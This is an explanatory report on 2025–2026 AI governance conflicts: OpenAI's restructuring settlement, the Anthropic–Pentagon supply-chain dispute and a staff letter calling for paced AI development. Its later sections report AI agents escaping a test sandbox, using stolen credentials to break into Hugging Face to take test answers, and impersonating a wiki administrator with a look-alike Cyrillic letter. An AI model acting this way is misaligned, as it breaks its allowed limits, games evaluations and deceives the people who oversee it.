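| Directors' duty on safety | Mission first | Balance mission and profit | Mission only |
| Directors' duty on other matters | Mission first | Balance mission and profit | Balance mission and profit |
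| Investors' profits | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
| Any future AGI | The nonprofit governs it | No special right | No special right |
| Promise to help a safer rival | In the charter | Not mentioned | In the charter |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

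The critics won a great deal compared with the December plan, but they lost key parts of the structure they had set out to defend, namely the profit caps, the nonprofit's claim on AGI and its direct management of the company. They called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Other advocates were less satisfied, as the rest of the headline of CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) suggests: "Critics say it's full of holes".

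The nonprofit's power over directors is weaker than it looks. Shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove at most a third of the board in any year. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit can't block such a vote alone, but its opponents would need about 90% of the remaining shares. A bigger problem is that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the deal closed. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that can halt a release. The terms required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the corporation's board.

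The nonprofit's financial stake could also affect its judgment. It gets its extra shares only if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this condition would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### A year of review instead of a weekend

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had only days to respond to a threat that most of their staff would leave. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings took more than a year to examine the restructuring plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Critics could answer each new version of the plan in writing, citing Delaware case law. Such citations would have persuaded few people on X during the weekend of the 2023 dispute.

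The bargaining power was also different, because staff resignations would not have hurt an attorney general, who could take OpenAI to court. OpenAI had told Bonta that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes", so a long delay would probably have hurt the company much more than him. Both officials therefore had a strong position regardless of what engineers and investors were saying online.

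The attorneys general listened to others besides the critics. The first term in California's memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties, and the introduction mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. The open letter's signatories had not asked for anything like this. Publicity mattered at the beginning, since Jennings opened her review in response to news of the plan. After that, a few dozen experts with a detailed legal argument seem to have had more influence than Musk, who owned X and could reach far more people.

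### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and order payments to OpenAI's charitable arm. The three weeks of testimony included the evidence about Altman's removal in 2023, but the verdict depended on when Musk had learned of OpenAI's plans.

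California allows three years to sue over a charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain unfairly. Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known about the move towards profit since at least 2017 and had pushed for it himself, according to Tom's Hardware. The jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, so his 2024 lawsuit came too late, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

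The nine jurors reached their unanimous decision on 18 May in less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", and suggested that Musk would struggle to overturn a finding of fact on appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

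The case ended on the deadlines, the only issue on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether anyone had stolen a charity. Musk announced an appeal and kept the same framing, writing that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" A Musk victory would not have automatically ended California's memorandum, which ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing.

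## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed over how the military could use Claude. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using it. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the department. Engineers and users criticized the deal so heavily that OpenAI announced stricter terms the following Monday. As of late November, the department had not withdrawn the supply chain risk label.

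### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than the public's. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Officials seemed content with these terms. They cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

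That autumn they told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his policy.

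Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he thought the law had not kept up with AI. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his argument that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless alone, into a picture of any American's life. Much of that might be legal, in which case a clause allowing all lawful uses would not prevent it.

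Defence officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into service. They objected mainly to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They also worried that Anthropic would raise questions at a critical moment, when a commander under attack could not wait for an answer. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

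Michael's other evidence was weaker. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the department he did not object to that use. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off after delivery, so it had no technical way to enforce the two limits. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The department's argument about who should decide was a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker one for treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur.

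### From ultimatum to blacklisting

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tue 24 Feb | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5pm on Friday to accept all lawful uses |
| Thu 26 Feb | Amodei refuses in public; staff at Google and OpenAI circulate a letter supporting him; Sam Altman tells OpenAI's staff that he shares Anthropic's limits |
| Fri 27 Feb | Trump bans Claude from federal agencies at 3:47pm; Hegseth announces the label on X a little over an hour later; OpenAI makes its own deal |
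| Sat 28 Feb | OpenAI publishes part of its contract |
| Mon 2 March | Altman announces new contract wording |
| Wed 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice of the label |

At the Tuesday meeting, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second implied that its product was essential. On Thursday he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Michael responded on X by calling him "a liar" with a "God complex".

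### A letter against giving in first

In the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff urged the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

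An early count in The Decoder gave 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Nolan put the total above 330 by Friday morning, and Engadget later counted more than 450, about half of them anonymous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand after the blacklisting. When the total was 450, almost 400 of the signatories worked at Google and just over 50 at OpenAI, where more than 700 people had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

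The 2026 signatories wanted two rival companies to refuse together, whereas the Google staff who had protested against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract, needed to persuade only their own employer. The signatories wrote that the department was trying to divide the companies through "fear that the other will give in", and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

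A small example shows when such a letter could help. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to one company.

| | Rival refuses | Rival gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 3 | 0 |
| Company gives in | 2 | 1 |

If both companies refuse, the department has to accept their limits, and each gets an acceptable contract. If only one refuses, that company gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival refuses. Refusing is then worth 3*p* on average, and giving in is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so the company does better by refusing if *p* is above one half. Executives who would like to refuse may therefore give in just because they expect their rival to. The letter changes their decision if its hundreds of signatures raise their estimate of *p* from 40% to 60%.

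Suppose that being the only supplier is worth 4 instead of 2. Giving in is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* that refusing is worth. The company gives in even if it is certain that its rival will refuse. The signatories were therefore too optimistic when they wrote that the department's strategy depended on ignorance. The strategy could also work if one company wanted its rival's business enough.

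Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's terms, although Axios reported that its model, Grok, was not seen as a full replacement for Claude. OpenAI's contract mattered much more. Altman had put his position in writing on Thursday, so Google's executives and his own staff knew what it was, but he still made a deal the next day. Whether he had given in depends on what the contract allowed.

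### What OpenAI agreed to, and what it changed

Altman had hinted at the difference from Anthropic in his Thursday memo to staff. He said that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, but that he would seek a contract covering all uses except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid some uses whether or not they were legal. OpenAI planned to rely on existing law and technical controls. It would run its models only in the cloud, where it could monitor them, and not on devices such as drones. Engineers with security clearances would watch how the military used the models.

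OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the contract's original wording and the wording added on 2 March.

| | Original contract | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful purposes | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban |
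| The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not mentioned | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law, regulation or department policy requires a human | Unchanged |

The original surveillance clause was weak because almost any rule would keep monitoring from being "unconstrained", and a lawyer could argue that information anyone can buy is not "private". On Saturday OpenAI said the contract made "explicit" that mass domestic surveillance was not a lawful use, but the clauses it published contained no such statement. The new wording came much closer to what the company had claimed.

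The ban could still be read narrowly. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which might mean that it forbids only what is already illegal. The next sentence counts against that reading because it mentions buying personal data, which the government can often do legally, and there would be little point in mentioning that if the ban covered only illegal acts. The ban also covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it might not apply to an analyst who traces a foreign suspect's contacts and collects records on thousands of Americans along the way.

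The amendment changed nothing about weapons. The department writes its own policy on when a human must be in control, so it could weaken the weapons clause by changing that policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, but the published text gives a date for only one of them, a 2023 directive on testing. The contract's restriction to the cloud is a stronger protection. The concession on surveillance was more than symbolic, but outsiders have little chance of checking how the surveillance and weapons clauses work in practice because the contract covers classified work.

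### Why OpenAI moved over a weekend

The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and that some users closed their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The ranking reflects how many people were installing Claude, so it doesn't show how many had left ChatGPT. On Monday Altman admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

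There is unusually good evidence here that the argument influenced the result. The new clause on bought data addresses the objection that Amodei raised on Thursday and that critics applied to OpenAI's contract over the weekend. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said it had become clear over the weekend that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about legal surveillance, TechRadar reported. Altman's post on X also repeated a message he had written for his staff, which suggests that he was at least as worried about them as about outsiders.

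The criticism gave Altman a reason to ask for the change, but it was also easy for the department to agree. By OpenAI's account, officials already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal, so they gave up little by saying so in writing. They had just banned their main supplier for classified work and had a strong reason to keep its replacement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached Michael and that they agreed on the change by 3 March, though nobody had formally signed it yet.

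The criticism focused on domestic surveillance, which may explain why the weapons clause stayed the same. Americans who use ChatGPT can easily imagine the government reading their own records, much as OpenAI's staff could imagine losing their own shares in 2024. Most of the people an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake live abroad and don't subscribe to ChatGPT.

### Conscience, veto power and opportunism

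Anthropic's supporters said it was risking a great deal of money for a principle. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called Amodei's statement "a beautiful act of integrity". Amodei's refusal was a costly signal, as Kokotajlo's had been at OpenAI. Michael, however, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic was using the negotiations for "public relations". The company did gain users, but it could hardly have planned on that, and it later told the court that the government's measures might cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

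Hegseth described the same refusal as an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He also mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism", an insult similar to those accelerationists had aimed at OpenAI's directors in 2023. Without the insults, his argument could appeal to people well outside his party, because many safety advocates also object to a few executives deciding how a country uses AI.

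Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more careful version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier that makes itself essential to the military and then reserves control over lawful uses.

The usual reply is that a supplier who sets terms isn't governing anyone, because the buyer can go elsewhere. That is convincing when only one company sets the terms, but less so if every leading company sets the same ones, as the letter's signatories wanted. The military could not then buy an unrestricted model of the same quality from anyone, and the limits would work rather like a law that no legislature had passed. Hegseth's complaint would therefore have been stronger if the letter had succeeded.

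The accusation of opportunism hurt OpenAI more than any other, since people could make it without reading the contract. OpenAI had taken a rival's place within hours of the blacklisting. It answered that it wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and had told the government that Anthropic should not get the label. Amodei didn't accept this, and in a message to staff that leaked in early March, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

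Far more of the outside briefs in the case supported Anthropic than the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In a May brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that nobody had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Many of the groups supporting Anthropic had no shared view of autonomous weapons, but they could join because the dispute was now also about whether the government may punish a company for disagreeing with it.

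### Two labels and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspends Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first label |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the second label |
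| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Strikes down the first label and blocks both bans |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second label by 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction in San Francisco still allowed the department to stop buying Claude, as long as it did so lawfully. Two weeks later, the appeals judges in Washington weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, and sided with the government for the time being.

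In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The entire official justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no support for his warning about hidden backdoors, which the government's lawyers no longer relied on. She also quoted an email in which Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here," about their draft contract. He sent it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label.

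Lin gave some weight to the punishment coming a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had set the deadline and threatened the label two days before Amodei published anything about the meeting. Michael's memo is much stronger evidence, because it lists the company's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the record did not mention a supply chain risk until after newspapers had reported the dispute.

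A week later, on 3 September, Michael posted on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). He was right, because Lin's judgment applied only to the first label and the second was still in force.

The appeals court upheld that second label on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had noted that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation.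 In his view, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth celebrated the ruling on X, writing "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk".

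On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government-wide ban and the order for contractors to drop all business with Anthropic remained blocked, but the department could still keep Claude out of military systems.

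### Why the department held out

The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's public statements had provoked the label. If Lin is right, arguing in public brought on the punishment, whereas Katsas's view implies that the department would have done the same to a company that refused silently. Publicity did not persuade Hegseth to give way on either account.

The condition that Dyck and his co-authors set out for Russian managers helps explain this. Hegseth did not depend on the people who were angry with him, because AI engineers could not resign from his department in large numbers and he had other suppliers. He did depend on Trump, who had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", so Silicon Valley's disapproval may have helped Hegseth. He had also told the public on X that his decision was "final", which made it embarrassing to reverse.

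Officials were more flexible about the contract than about the label. Within days they gave OpenAI a written ban on domestic surveillance, close to one of the two limits they had refused Anthropic, and on 4 March Michael thought a deal with Amodei was near. The emails in the court record end that day. Anthropic received its formal notice the same day, and the government says that was also when Amodei's leaked message to staff appeared, which called much of what OpenAI and the department were saying "straight up lies". Either the notice or the leak could have ended the talks, and if the leak did, Amodei's blunt message to his staff harmed him more than anything he had said in public.

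The posts did influence one decision-maker, Lin, but as evidence rather than pressure. She relied on what Trump and Hegseth had written on Truth Social and X to infer why they had acted. She thought announcing the punishment online before the formal process had begun made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic. The company would have had a harder case if Hegseth had made no public statement and sent only a legal letter.

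A new product seems to have done more than the campaign did to get the government talking to Anthropic again. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to use Mythos, although the department was still telling the courts that it could not trust Anthropic.

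## The 2026 staff letter on pacing AI and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the American government to help make a slowdown in AI development possible. Six weeks later one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X that drew far more views than the announcements of the best-known earlier resignations. By the end of November OpenAI had shelved a model and Anthropic had delayed training one. Both companies had been talking about a slowdown since June, so it is hard to tell how much Coxon's thread contributed to these decisions.

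### A request for the means to slow down

In June, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. (Frontier development is work on the most capable models.) Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before.

Then OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were taking a cybersecurity test when they found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI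 connected it with its own testing.

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz pointed out that they were asking for preparations, not for anyone to change speed yet.

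*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. So did Jan Leike and Todor Markov, who had both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, even though senior executives at their own companies had signed by name. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter a few days later.

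Asking the government suited the problem better than asking companies to hold out together, which the February letter to Google and OpenAI had done. A company may gain by carrying on even if it is sure its competitors will pause. A government would remove that gain if it could check what every company was doing and hold them all to the same rules.

Executives could also sign the letter easily because it made no demands on their companies. The long list of senior names therefore shows how widely people in the industry shared the worry, but gives little evidence of whether staff could force an employer to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, too, said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

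### Coxon's thread, hour by hour

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. Each X post's ID number includes the time it was posted, so the replies by Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks can be dated to the minute. The times below are Pacific.

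| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tue 8 Sept, 4:46pm | The *Wall Street Journal* publishes an exclusive story quoting Coxon |
| 5:04pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By 5:19pm | Three accounts that cover AI policy have reposted it with comments |
| 6:27pm | Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies that Coxon is right |
| 11:18pm | Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, posts a thread of his own |
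| Wed 9 Sept | Coxon tells Axios that he left before his Anthropic shares vested |
| Sat 12 Sept | Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower progress |
| Sun 13 Sept | Amodei tells CNN that he mostly agrees with Coxon |

*I Agree With Jacob*, a software blogger's account of the episode (paddo, 2026), reports the *Journal*'s story and the three early reposts, which some sceptics took as signs of a coordinated campaign. Paddo answers that anyone who leaves with a message gives a newspaper advance notice, and that this has no bearing on whether the message is true. That seems right, though Kuran and Sunstein would call it the work of availability entrepreneurs, and the advance notice gave Coxon a head start that most people who resign don't have.

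Coxon began by accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said neither was acting responsibly. In the third of his seven posts, he said AI's own developers sincerely believed it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He said executives toned this down for the press but admitted their fear in private. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but kept racing because they trusted nobody else to reach superintelligence first.

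Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic confirmed the belief. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both Hubinger and Marks. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

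Hubinger and Coxon were more careful about the accusation. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race went on. His criticism was of the decision to race, which he called irresponsible, so he had no indefensible document like the 2024 exit agreements for a reporter to publish.

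Hubinger's estimate was also less new to researchers than to everyone else. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that other serious researchers put the chance at effectively zero. Nobody can measure the probability of such an event, so Hubinger's reply is evidence only of what a well-placed person thinks.

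### What the sceptics answered

Many engineers thought the idea was nonsense. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed it on the atmosphere inside AI companies. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), a software engineer recalls a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends announced in a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading. Students screamed, pulled out cables and ran, and the pranksters couldn't stop the panic. The story shows how fear can spread, but the pranksters knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger and Marks study these systems for a living and seem to mean what they say.

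Benthall (2026) made a more precise objection in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He treats risk as the product of a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He argued that Coxon's supporters had said clearly that everyone was exposed but had named the hazard only as "AI", a term too vague to assign a probability to. He also remarked that the warnings had returned just as AI companies were about to go public.

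Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. This was a little unfair, because Coxon had written that pacing agreements between American companies now looked more feasible, and that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But he didn't explain how either would work, and the general public could do very little with either.

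Investors seem to have been unmoved. A remark circulated in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, supposedly called the thread "outlandish", but paddo couldn't find an original source for it. Ten weeks later investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record. Some may have thought the warning was hype, while others could have believed it and still expected to make money in the meantime.

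### Why this resignation and not the others

Coxon's opening post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's post from May 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post got about a million views in its first two days.

Some reports treated the post's views as a count of people. Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X" telling the world that opinion had shifted. Views overcount people, and seeing a post does not mean agreeing with it. Likes and reposts give a better idea of how many accounts responded. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the post on 12 September with 167 million views, 783,000 likes and 162,000 reposts, or one like per 213 views and about one repost per 1,000.

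Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views, which is about five times the rate for Coxon's. The difference suggests that Coxon's post stood out more because X and the press showed it to so many people than because those people were unusually keen to repost it. It doesn't mean they found Coxon less convincing, since posts that spread beyond their natural audience tend to get a weaker response.

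Coxon's accusation, which his colleagues had not fully endorsed, also drew far more views on X than his belief about extinction. His third post, which states that belief, had 24.1 million views on 10 September, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That was roughly a fifth of the count at about that time for his opening post, which made the accusation.

Several explanations for the thread's reach are in circulation, and the three resignations allow a rough test.

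| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | 169 million |
| Support from people still at the company | Altman: "He's right we have a lot more to do" | Little or none | Several senior researchers |
| Opinion on data centres | Hardly an issue | Turning hostile | Majority opposed |
| AI agents breaking into other companies' systems | Not in the news | Not in the news | In the news since July |

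Paddo thinks the thread went viral because "the building confirmed it", whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the thread, early enough to have influenced most of its views. But not every earlier resignation met with silence. OpenAI's chief executive publicly agreed with Leike, who still got only 6.1 million views. Perhaps what was confirmed mattered more than the confirmation itself, since a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies makes a much more striking headline than "a lot more to do".

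The shares Coxon gave up can't explain why his post began to spread, because it already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the loss. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This was a costly signal and a useful reply to people who think talk of extinction is advertising, but it was weaker than it looked because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

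Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public mood. Pollsters found that opinion on data centres turned in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People already angry with AI companies may well have been more willing to believe that those companies were dangerous. Still, worrying about electricity bills is very different from fearing extinction. The public was also just as hostile in July, when the staff letter drew nothing like the same reaction, despite having many more signatories and much more senior ones.

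The incidents have the same weakness, since the Hugging Face attack came before the letter, but there was more news by September. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026), who dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person, counted three major cases. The latest became public days before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. One made an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing a Latin "e" with the nearly identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra, and on the day of the thread it announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem in mathematics. Anyone following the news that week had new reasons to think AI was both powerful and badly controlled.

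The last explanation is what Mowshowitz, quoted by paddo, called a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once they see others doing so. The anonymous signatures in July suggest that some staff were hiding their views. But Hubinger and Pachocki, the best-known people who spoke up, had signed the letter by name, and Pachocki had published his own warning two days before Coxon's thread. If there was a preference cascade, it was among less prominent employees, and the evidence would be how many of the 267 have since put their names to the same view.

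The three resignations differed in at least four ways, so nobody can isolate the difference that mattered. The combination that best fits the timing is a sentence anyone could understand, a newspaper story ready to accompany it, and a quick reply from a senior colleague, in a week when AI was already leading the news.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after the thread. He wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds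 of billions of dollars of damage. This is the kind of specific hazard that Benthall had asked for.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law got in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

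Neither of the reasons Amodei gave was the thread, and much of this was probably in preparation before 8 September. He had signed the July letter, from which he took the phrase "pacing the frontier". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within hours. Their speed suggests that some of them knew what was coming. A company could hardly have devised a plan for embedded evaluators and won over its competitors in four days, though it could have brought forward the publication date.

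The thread's effect on journalists' questions is much easier to see. On CNN, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, in almost the words Hubinger had used: "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) complains that Amodei avoided the question by insisting that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that claim almost at once.

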